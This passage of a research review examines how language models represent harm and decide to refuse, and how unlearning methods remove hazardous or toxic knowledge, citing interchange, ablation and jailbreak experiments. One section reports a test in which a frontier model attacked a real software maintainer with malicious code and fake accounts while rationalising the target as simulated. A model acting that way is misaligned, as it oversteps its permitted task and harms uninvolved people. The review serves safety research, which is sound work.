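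Refusal must respond to more than the harm signal, though, because that signal produces only a third of the full shift, and about three quarters of the full shift comes from outside even the widest moral slice. The experiment doesn't identify what else is involved. Some of it may be signals for particular kinds of harm, which an average harmfulness direction would miss, and some may be the request's subject or wording. The result supports the claim that refusal in OLMo-3 uses little of the moral content more strongly than the claim that it uses only harm.

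The sample is also small. The refusal column uses 42 pairs, the original 23 plus 19 that Reblitz-Richardson wrote to repeat the experiment. At 16 directions, the 95% interval for refusal runs from 0.13 to 0.41, well below the 0.66 for judgement. But the paper gives no interval for the gap between the two columns. The closest comparison it gives has an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The 19 new pairs alone were inconclusive. A single author did all of this work, but publicly fixed the analysis rules before computing the main results.

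OLMo-3 is also a slightly awkward model for this purpose because it doesn't refuse much. Reblitz-Richardson wrote requests that escalate in five steps, for example from planning a monthly budget to laundering money. OLMo-3 refused at most 17% of the harmful ones at any step. Since its refusals track the seriousness of a request so loosely, it's perhaps unsurprising that they depend little on what the model represents about right and wrong.

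### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped the moral content at its twelfth layer, refusal moved 0.85 of the full shift and moral judgement moved 0.79. The harmfulness direction alone gave 0.59. So refusal in Llama seems to use about as much moral content as moral judgement does.

Some of the contrast with OLMo-3 depends on the choice of layer. At layer 12, OLMo-3 scored 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much narrower gap than at the later layer used in the main experiment. Reblitz-Richardson chose layer 12 for Llama because the model's decision had not yet settled there, and acknowledges that nearby layers would have been equally legitimate. By layer 16, adding harmful content from the paired request still strengthened Llama's refusal, but removing harmful content no longer weakened it.

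Qwen2.5-7B falls in between. Refusal followed 0.54 of the shift, compared with 0.38 for the harmfulness direction alone, so refusal uses something beyond that direction. The experiment had only 19 pairs, too few to establish whether refusal uses as much moral content as judgement does.

The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational, with no interchange result. While the model wrote out its reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harmfulness direction and 0.13 with the remaining moral content. At the end of the instruction, the cosine with harmfulness was 0.977, but the two directions at that point come from nearly the same sets of requests, so they were almost certain to be similar.

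GPT-OSS also changed its decisions when Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into its reasoning. An argument that the request was harmful made it refuse all seven harmless requests tested. An argument for the opposite conclusion made it answer six of ten harmful requests that it normally refused, and five of the same ten in a repeat. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a reasoning model's refusal can depend on a judgement it writes down, as well as on any signal it computes while processing the request.

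The four models differ in size, training data and training method, so four results aren't enough to explain why one uses more moral content than another. The results show that a finding about refusal in one model family may not hold in another.

### What remains when the refusal direction is gone

If refusal uses only a narrow signal, removing the refusal direction should not impair moral judgement. This held in OLMo-3, where the removal lowered the refusal rate on borderline and harmful requests from 0.25 to 0.00. Accuracy on 48 questions about right and wrong stayed near 0.75, and a probe could still decode moral content from the activations with an accuracy of 1.0.

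Reblitz-Richardson then compared three models on a separate set of plainly harmful requests. The figures are percentages before and after the removal:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Moral questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5 → 0 | 75 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 → 0 | 87.5 → 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 → 47.5 | 75 → 60.4 |

With 48 questions, the changes in OLMo-3 and Qwen amount to two or three answers each. Llama answered seven fewer questions correctly, while removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 75%. At half strength, the intervention already made Llama answer four fewer questions correctly, though its refusal rate was still 90%. So the drop in refusals can't have caused the damage to Llama's judgement. More likely, Llama's refusal direction also carries moral content, which would fit the interchange result. In GPT-OSS, no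 single direction removed more than 4% of refusals without also making the output incoherent.

The probe's perfect score adds little to this, since the probe scored 100% at every stage of training. The 48 questions are better evidence, but they test whether the model can tell right from wrong in short scenarios, not whether it can tell that the requests it has just stopped refusing are harmful.

Whether refusal needs moral judgement is a separate question, which could be tested by removing a model's moral judgement and measuring how often it still refuses. Reblitz-Richardson removed the moral judgement direction from one layer of OLMo-3. Refusals rose from 62 to 74 in 100 harmful requests, and no request went from refused to answered. Removing random directions changed no decisions. But the model still answered 76% of the moral questions correctly, compared with 74% before, so it hadn't lost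 its moral judgement, and the experiment can't show whether refusal depends on that judgement.

The same kind of single-layer removal, applied to the refusal direction itself, changed about half of the model's decisions. Oddly, more of them changed towards refusing (33) than towards complying (17). The complete loss of refusals in the table came from a more thorough intervention, so "removing the refusal direction" can refer to two interventions with quite different effects.

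Even an unaltered OLMo-3 complied about as often when it understood the moral content of a request (77%) as when it didn't (73%). By contrast, the nine models in Han and colleagues' camera-style test refused about twice as often when they understood the request.

### From early layers to a late gate

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used a related method to study where in a model the decision forms. They tested six small Qwen and Llama models on pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb and a request for one on making a book. They ran each model on the harmful prompt, replaced one component's activations with those from the harmless prompt, and measured whether the model's next-token prediction moved towards its prediction for the harmless prompt.

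This method is called *causal mediation analysis*. For a component $M$, the indirect effect is

$$IE(M) = |P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}}| - |P^{*}_{\text{harmful}}(M) - P_{\text{harmless}}|,$$

where each $P$ is a probability distribution over the next token, the star marks the run with the replacement, and the bars add up the differences over all tokens. Suppose the two predictions start 1.2 apart and the replacement brings them to 0.9. The effect is then 0.3, and the component carried some of the difference between the prompts. A negative effect means that the replacement pushed the predictions further apart.

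Replacements in the middle layers had almost no effect. Those in the late layers had clearly positive effects, except in the last layer, where the effects were negative in all six models. The positive effects came mostly from the late layers' MLP blocks, which transform the information at each token. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, had little effect except in the first and last layers, where their effects were negative.

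Ganguli and Moraffah interpret this as a three-step process. Early layers detect from context that a prompt is harmful, late MLP blocks turn that information into a signal to refuse or comply, and the last layer acts as a gate that responds to the signal. They present the last two steps as a hypothesis.

The evidence for a gate is weak. Replacing "bomb" with "book" changes the subject as well as the harm, and the next token can depend on either. In the worked example, the model's most likely next token was "calor", and after the replacements it was "shelter", "shell" or a full stop. None of these looks like the start of a refusal or of a tutorial. Four of the six models are base models, which have had no training in refusing, and they show the same pattern. If the pattern came from a refusal mechanism, it should look different in those four.

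The negative effect in the last layer is puzzling. Replacing everything that layer passes on with its harmless counterpart should make the model predict exactly what it predicts on the harmless prompt, which would give the largest possible positive effect. Perhaps Ganguli and Moraffah replaced less than their description suggests, or perhaps the paired prompts differ in length and their tokens don't line up.

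Their account also differs from what Reblitz-Richardson found in OLMo-3, where attention contributed most of the movement along the refusal direction and MLP blocks contributed 38%. The attention heads that contributed most were in layers 11 to 16 of 32. Both results could be right if the middle layers determine whether the model refuses and the late layers produce the wording, since Reblitz-Richardson measured an internal direction while Ganguli and Moraffah measured the next word. The two studies agree that the end of the prompt matters most. Replacing activations for the last quarter of the prompt had by far the largest effect, which is consistent with a decision that forms just before the answer.

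### An attack the model called harmful

All of these experiments used small models and single requests. A more serious case of a model recognizing harm without refraining from it occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's frontier model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its usual cyber safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

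In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that a target might use in order to reach that target. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 chose to attack the maintainer as a step toward a permitted goal. Nobody had asked it to do so, so there was no harmful request to refuse. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may do little to prevent such decisions.

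During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise, so it might have been mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation with simulated tools. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the history of a model's work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the attack.

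With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But the clarifications didn't change what it did, and even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, which they found concerning. But the instruction stopped the attack in the other 22, whereas none of the 16 earlier clarifications about the maintainer had stopped it. In this setting, the model's actions seem to have depended far more on what it thought its instructions were than on its judgement of harm.

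Five of the six other models in the main comparison, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause harm. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The gap between what models said and what they did depends somewhat on the question they were asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

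A model that can recognize harm when asked may not consider harm while it works. When models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did address whether the maintainer was real, it often argued badly. In 90% of its answers to that question, it treated a configuration file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues counted 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring that conclusion.

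They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they had no access to the training details. As further support, when they repeated the question after each step of the attack, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, despite having no new evidence. So part of the problem is that the model's recognition weakened as the task went on.

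In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the six other models. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. The reasoning of Opus 5 and several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, so recognizing the harm or the limits may well have been what stopped them. But the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of those models' better behaviour this suspicion explains.

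All of this evidence comes from what the models wrote, so it can't show whether a model carries a strong harmfulness signal throughout the attack and acts against it, or computes the signal only when someone asks. Reading the activations during the attack could show which is happening. If the signal is there all along, a monitor could use it even when the model explains the harm away in its written reasoning.

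## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and toxic language

As Orgad and colleagues found, removing a small set of a model's weights can stop it from writing harmful answers while leaving much of its knowledge in place. *Unlearning* aims to remove the knowledge by training a finished model further until it can no longer answer questions about a chosen subject. This costs far less than filtering the training data and training a new model.

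Unlearning that removed knowledge from a model would directly test Barez and colleagues' concern that a model can't recognize a harm it no longer understands. But some of the best-known methods mostly change how the model behaves when the subject comes up, which requires it to detect the subject in some way.

### How RMU works

Hazardous knowledge is difficult to test publicly because the questions themselves could teach it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that stay close to dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive parts. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing about the subject scores about 25%. MMLU, a test in the same format, covers ordinary academic subjects and is used to check whether the model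 has kept its general knowledge. Neither test measures whether a model can recognize a harmful request.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It needs two collections of text. The forget set contains biology papers and documents about hacking, and the retain set contains ordinary text from Wikipedia. Before training, the researchers choose a random direction $u$ of length 1 and a scale $c$. Training then pushes the activations for every token $t$ of a hazardous text towards the point $c\,u$:

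$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right].$$

A second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were in the original model:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2\right].$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how much the retain term counts.

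In two dimensions, suppose a virology text produces the activations $(2, 1)$ and a Wikipedia article produces $(0.8, -0.6)$. Let $u = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $cu = (8, 6)$. At the start, the forget loss is $6^2 + 5^2 = 61$ and the retain loss is 0. Training moves the virology activations towards $(8, 6)$ and penalizes any movement of the Wikipedia activations. The target carries no information the rest of the network can use. It is also unusually far from zero, and Li and colleagues found signs that later layers process such large activations poorly.

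They computed the loss at one layer and changed the weights of only three. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Zephyr's accuracy also fell on 122 unpublished biology questions, which the researchers had withheld as too sensitive.

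RMU hasn't worked this well on every model. When Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 3 8B in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, accuracy on the biology questions fell only from 71.2% to 49.4%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 62.1% to 40.1%. According to earlier work that Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) review in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, further training can often recover unlearned knowledge, and much of it may remain in the weights.

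### Refusal, ignorance and gibberish

A model that scores 25% on WMDP might refuse to answer an open question about the subject, say that it doesn't know, or produce gibberish.

Li and colleagues attacked Yi-34B with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a prompt, makes a model answer it. The attack worked on the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but after RMU the model was still producing gibberish at 2,500 steps.

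*Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), describes replies from unlearned models that start with a statement of ignorance but then give a few valid suggestions, so they are still harmful. Replies can also be fluent but unrelated to the question. When Gandikota and colleagues attacked a model from which they had erased bioweapons knowledge, it wrote about a Japanese band formed in 1999.

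These outcomes are different evidence about whether the model recognizes a hazardous request. A refusal suggests that the model has classified the request, at least by topic. A model that lacks the information would probably say it doesn't know, but a developer can also train a model to say this about things it does know. Gibberish is harder to explain by missing knowledge alone, because a model that had never been trained on virology would presumably treat a virology question like any other it couldn't answer, by guessing or admitting that it didn't know.

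The choice between refusal, ignorance and gibberish is less obvious for a developer who only wants to prevent misuse. *UnUnlearning*, by Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, points out that a refusal can help an attacker by revealing which recipes are worth having. Ignorant or gibberish answers reveal less, but they don't explain to an honest user why the model didn't help.

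The usual scores don't separate these outcomes. WMDP takes the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, so it doesn't test full replies. Li, Shi and colleagues search each reply for phrases typical of refusals and count an attack as successful if there are none, so gibberish would count as a dangerous answer. *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), instead uses a classifier to label replies as harmful or safe, which would presumably label gibberish as safe. These last two methods could therefore give opposite results for the same unlearned model.

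### A breakdown limited to one subject

If a model fails on questions about pathogens and works normally on everything else, something inside it must differ between the two kinds of question. With RMU, this follows from the loss. In the example above, suppose the model gave the virology text and the Wikipedia article the same activations. Those activations would need to be close to both $(8, 6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the lowest possible total loss would be 47.7, at the midpoint. The loss can approach zero only if the model gives the two texts different activations. RMU therefore trains the model to distinguish hazardous text from ordinary text, and may make the difference easier to read from the activations than it was before.

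Gandikota and colleagues compared the size of Zephyr's activations on the forgotten subjects before and after unlearning. After RMU, the activations remained abnormal through all the later layers. A program might therefore be able to detect the forgotten subjects by measuring only the length of the activation vector, without a trained probe.

Ablations of ELM also suggest that its retain term keeps the damage confined to one subject. Without that term, MMLU accuracy fell from 56.6% to 23.6%, no better than guessing. Because the model failed across subjects, its failure on hazardous questions was no evidence that it could distinguish them from harmless ones.

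Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of the RMU models, using half of the WMDP questions for training and half for testing, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. The probes had to pick the correct answer out of four, so their failure suggests that the answers are no longer easy to read from the activations, but it isn't evidence that the topic is also hard to read. A probe trained on topic labels, such as "about pathogens" and "not about pathogens", would probably succeed given the abnormal activations.

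So an RMU model probably still distinguishes the forgotten subject, but it seems to respond to the topic more than to harm. The retain set came from Wikipedia, so the model never had to distinguish a weapon from a vaccine. After RMU, Zephyr also lost much of its accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are introductory and mostly harmless.

It is also doubtful whether the model could use the distinction to answer a question about harm. To classify a request about anthrax as harmful or harmless, the model must first process the request, and the word "anthrax" may trigger the same scrambled activations that stop it from answering. It might then produce gibberish instead of a classification. In that case, an RMU model could be a worse monitor than a model never trained on biology, which could at least recognize from the request that somebody wanted to make people ill.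 A separate program that reads the model's activations wouldn't have this problem.

### Erasing a concept with the model's own classifier

Gandikota and colleagues propose Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method that explicitly uses recognition. It relies on the fact that any language model can serve as a classifier. If a passage is much more probable after "written by a specialist in bioweapons" than after "written by a novice", then by Bayes' rule the model in effect classifies it as specialist writing.

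ELM uses the original model's two sets of probabilities to work out what the new model should write. For each next token $x_t$, given the text so far $x_{<t}$, the target is

$$P_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t \mid \text{novice}, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid \text{expert}, x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ controls the strength of the change. Suppose the only two possible next tokens are a technical term, with probability 0.6, and a vague word, with 0.4. After the expert prompt the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice prompt they are 0.3 and 0.7. With $\eta = 1$, the technical term gets $0.6 \times 0.3/0.8 = 0.225$ and the vague word gets $0.4 \times 0.7/0.2 = 1.4$. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.14 and 0.86. The new model learns to write the vague word.

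As in RMU, a retain term keeps the model's predictions on other text unchanged. For smaller models, another term trains the model to keep writing fluently after a question about the erased subject. The table compares ELM with RMU. The last column gives the perplexity of the models' replies to hazardous questions. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model's predictions, and it is usually high for gibberish.

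| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

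On Zephyr, ELM removes about as much knowledge as RMU and leaves the model's writing more fluent. On Llama, ELM removes far more, but the replies are less fluent as measured by perplexity. RMU's low perplexity on Llama isn't necessarily a strength, since the model retained many of the answers and may have kept giving them. Repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

The model's own classification seems to affect the result. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target with random values, Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions was still 57.9%. They also found that the largest models stayed fluent without the fluency term, and suggest that larger models have more precise internal classifiers. If so, it is easier to make a model forget a concept that it recognizes well.

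With a classifier like ELM's, removing a model's ability to produce expert text could also remove its ability to recognize it. The classifier compares the model's probabilities of writing a text under two prompts, and ELM changes how the model writes. If the model writes about bioweapons like a novice under either prompt, the classifier loses the contrast it depends on.

But telling an expert from a novice is different from telling harm from harmlessness, and other signals of harm may survive. ELM's activations on the erased subjects were abnormal in the early layers and returned to their usual size in the middle ones, so a detector might still find a signal in the early layers. In one of the paper's sample replies, the ELM model was asked a harmless question about two families of viruses and vaccine development. It rambled and then wrote "This sounds too dangerous to pursue". It had apparently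 lost the facts but kept an association between viruses and danger, which it misapplied here. This is only one reply, though, and the model may have learned such phrases from the novice's side of the training.

### From theft to bomb-making

RMU and ELM target a subject, while other methods train the model not to write particular harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral with a method called Safe Unlearning. Its loss has three parts, which lower the probability of the harmful answer relative to the original model, raise the probability of the refusal, and preserve ordinary conversation.

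They then tested the models on 100 different harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of these requests that succeeded under three kinds of attack, and the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the models refused. "Prefilled" means the attacker writes the first words of the answer, and PAIR is an automatic attack that keeps rewriting the prompt.

| Model and training | Hand-written jailbreaks | Prefilled | PAIR | Harmless refused |
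|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defence | 67.8 | 87 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Llama, trained on refusals only | 54.3 | 88 | 69 | 4.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 11.6 |
| Llama, Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 0 | 15 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, no defence | 74.2 | 92 | 73 | 2.8 |
| Mistral, trained on refusals only | 27.3 | 85 | 65 | 5.6 |
| Mistral, RMU | 14.6 | 3 | 52 | 2.0 |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 1.7 | 0 | 26 | 7.2 |

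Training included neither the test requests nor any jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues call the spread to new requests a ripple effect, in which a model that unlearns how to steal also unlearns how to build a bomb. Safe Unlearning's direct training on refusals does not fully explain this, because the version of RMU in the table has no refusal term and its effect also spread to the new requests.

However, the models probably did not forget how to make bombs, since training on theft does not identify the facts a bomb-maker needs. The evidence for forgetting is that harmful answers became extremely improbable, but that would also happen if the models had learned not to write harmful answers of any kind. Orgad and colleagues' pruning experiments suggest that models produce different kinds of harmful answers through a shared mechanism, which would explain how training on theft could suppress answers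 about bomb-making without removing the knowledge.

The models' answers to harmless questions support this reading. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 such questions that draw on the same knowledge as the unlearned answers. A model that had unlearned how to download pirated files without getting caught still explained the legal uses of a VPN, and one that had unlearned how to contaminate a city's water still explained how the water supply works. Llama gave a detailed, useful answer to 97% of these questions and Mistral to 99%.

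Safe Unlearning also provides some of the best evidence that a model can still tell requests apart after unlearning. In the original Llama, the probability of beginning an answer with "Here" was 0.230 after a new request about compromising a high-security laboratory. Safe Unlearning reduced it to less than one in ten billion. After a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability only fell from 0.934 to 0.928. "Here" is harmless in itself, so the difference must come from what the model computed about the request.

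That computation is cruder than these two examples suggest. Llama refused 29.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, which the test's designers wrote to sound alarming. The effect also spread less well to some subtle harms, such as a request to sort people's profiles by nationality, which can lead to biased answers without requiring dangerous knowledge. It also spread less well to requests that are harmful only in context, such as one for help building a chemical sprayer. The unlearned model seems to react to openly harmful requests and to those that merely look like them.

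*Constrained knowledge unlearning* (CKU), from Li, Shi and colleagues, tries to protect useful knowledge more directly. It scores each weight in selected layers by how much changing it would affect the model's answers to ordinary instructions:

$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,|W \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x)|\,\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on an ordinary instruction $x$, $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$ is its gradient, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A weight scores highly if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it. CKU locks the highest-scoring neurons in each layer and trains the others to make harmful answers less probable. Locking 80% gave the best safety results.

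In Llama 2, CKU reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an attack that writes readable jailbreak prompts, from 20.8% to 6.5%. Average accuracy on general tests barely changed, from 57.54% to 57.51%. But an attack that varies how the model picks its words still succeeded 71% of the time without a system prompt, down from 92%. The keyword test may exaggerate that figure by counting nonsense as success. Even so, the result is little evidence that CKU removed the harmful knowledge.

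The paper also mentions, without giving figures, that CKU models may struggle to give nuanced explanations in complex or ambiguous cases. Unlearning could have weakened their ability to critique harmful content without weakening their ability to refuse it. But the paper doesn't compare explanations from before and after unlearning, so this could also be an ordinary weakness of 7-billion-parameter models.

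### Unlearning toxic language

Unlearning toxic language differs from unlearning hazardous knowledge because a model needs very little information to insult someone. Atil and colleagues first tried the RMU variant they had used for hazardous knowledge, but it reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. They then designed an objective that acts on the model's representation of toxicity.

They trained linear probes to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text at several layers of the original model. The weights of each probe give a toxicity direction $w_i$ for its layer $i$. For a toxic text $x$, with activations $h_i(x)$ at the last token, the forget loss is

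$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{toxic}}}\left[\sum_{i \in I}\left(h_i(x) \cdot w_i\right)^2\right].$$

The loss is zero when the activations are at right angles to the toxicity direction in every chosen layer. Reducing the loss to zero has the same effect as ablating that direction, except that the change is learned in the model's weights and applies only to toxic text.

Atil and colleagues applied the loss to nine layers because the directions in different layers had little in common. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Toxicity in the models' output fell by 6% to 24%, depending on the model.

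RMU and the toxicity loss should affect recognition in opposite ways. RMU moves the model's representations of hazardous text to an unusual region, where they are easy to detect. The toxicity loss removes the signal that toxicity probes use, so the original probes should become less accurate. If the model uses the same signal when asked whether a comment is abusive, its answers might get worse too.

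The signal may not disappear completely, though. The loss applies only to toxic text, so harmless text can keep a strongly negative value along the direction while the value for toxic text is near zero. A probe with a new cut-off could still separate them. The loss rose during training in some late layers of Qwen and OLMo, so toxic text still produced a signal there.

The result also suggests that reading and writing toxic language depend partly on the same representation. The probes learned their directions from texts that the model read, and pushing activations away from those directions changed what the model wrote. The shared part may be small, however, because the reduction is modest and the paper doesn't compare it with the effect of pushing activations away from random directions.

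Atil and colleagues measured only the toxicity of generated text and accuracy on MMLU. They didn't test whether the models could still identify toxic comments, and MMLU wouldn't reveal a loss of that ability. It would be easy to test by having each model classify a set of labelled comments before and after unlearning. The result would matter to anyone who wanted to use the same model to write replies and moderate a forum.

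### Damage to neighbouring subjects

A monitor for biological misuse needs to know ordinary biology, so damage to knowledge of neighbouring subjects could weaken detection even if the model kept a general sense of harm. RMU lowered performance in virology and computer security, and Gandikota and colleagues found that ELM slightly lowered performance in closely related subjects. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested models on dangerous scientific requests in *SoSBench* and found that unlearning reduces risk but may harm performance on tasks that need a lot of scientific knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues didn't unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

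The most direct test of this problem pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same concept. For *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) collected 2,583 such pairs covering 68 concepts, including encryption, surveillance and chemical synthesis. They trained models on both the harmful and the harmless answers, then used four methods to unlearn the harmful ones. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and for helpfulness. The difference between the two averages is the *contextual separation*:

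$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness on harmless questions} - \text{harmfulness on harmful questions}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of answer, before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
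| Harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the harmful answers badly. SimNPO penalizes their probability more gently, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the harmful words. The last two rows show comparison models that never learned the harmful answers in the experiment.

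Gradient ascent removed nearly all of the model's harmful behavior but left it nearly useless. The other methods kept most of the model's helpfulness but left some of the harmful behavior. RMU worked better in larger models, and its separation in the Qwen family rose from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. Unlearning methods may therefore work better in practice than most experiments suggest, because the experiments use smaller models.

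Which concepts were separated well depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in the smallest Qwen, and among the three worst for every method in Llama. So a developer who checks one model for damage can't assume the same subjects will be safe in another.

Separation is an imperfect measure of recognition, because a model can score well either by recognizing harmful uses or by never having learned the harmful answers, as in the last row. The harmful answers came from GPT-3.5 and the harmless ones from GPT-5, so a model might also learn to separate two writing styles. ConceptGuard also leaves out bioterrorism and other subjects with no obvious harmless use, which are the ones developers most want to remove.

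None of the main experiments in these papers compared how well a model identified harmful requests before and after unlearning. They measured answers to exam questions, the harmfulness of replies, fluency and general knowledge. Each of these measures could stay the same while the model got worse at identifying harmful requests. ConceptGuard's question pairs would suit such a test well, because a model that judged by topic alone would give both questions the same verdict.

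### Rebuilding a removed concept

Even perfect unlearning might not be enough. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a user can put a removed concept back by defining it in the prompt, though they don't test this with an experiment.

Their example is a model that knows a few basic facts about animals. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. But the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat and ask questions about it, and the model can reason about tigers again. In the paper's notation, the unlearned model $\hat{M}$ behaves like the original $M$ once it has the right prompt:

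$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}),$$

where $\hat{X}$ stands for the questions about the removed concept. They think the same could happen with bombs, since a model that helps with school chemistry keeps much of the chemistry that a bomb-maker would use.

A better unlearning method could not prevent this weakness, because a model that had never encountered the concept would have it too. The argument also applies to filtering the data before training. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will always need to filter requests and answers as well.

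The argument is stronger for some concepts than for others. A user can supply the concept of a tiger with a one-sentence definition, but a working protocol for growing a pathogen includes details that no definition contains and that somebody had to find by experiment. A user who could supply all of those details in a prompt would hardly need the model. So unlearning might still keep long, specific and hard-to-derive knowledge from users, while doing little to withhold a concept that a clever reader could work out.

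Whether the unlearned model would notice a user rebuilding a dangerous concept depends on how the user defines it. If the user describes a substance that expands violently and destroys buildings, the description includes the harm, and a model with ordinary common sense could recognize it without the word "bomb". If the user lists only molecular properties and reaction conditions, nothing in the request suggests harm. The original model could have recognized the danger because it had learned that those properties indicate an explosive. The unlearned model would have to work that out first, and even then it might treat the result as an unfamiliar but interesting chemical.

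The same applies to the hidden camera. A model with no concept of covert filming could still object if the user mentioned that the flatmate mustn't find out. But if the user asked only how to power a small lens inside a flowerpot, the model would need to know that people use such devices to film others secretly.

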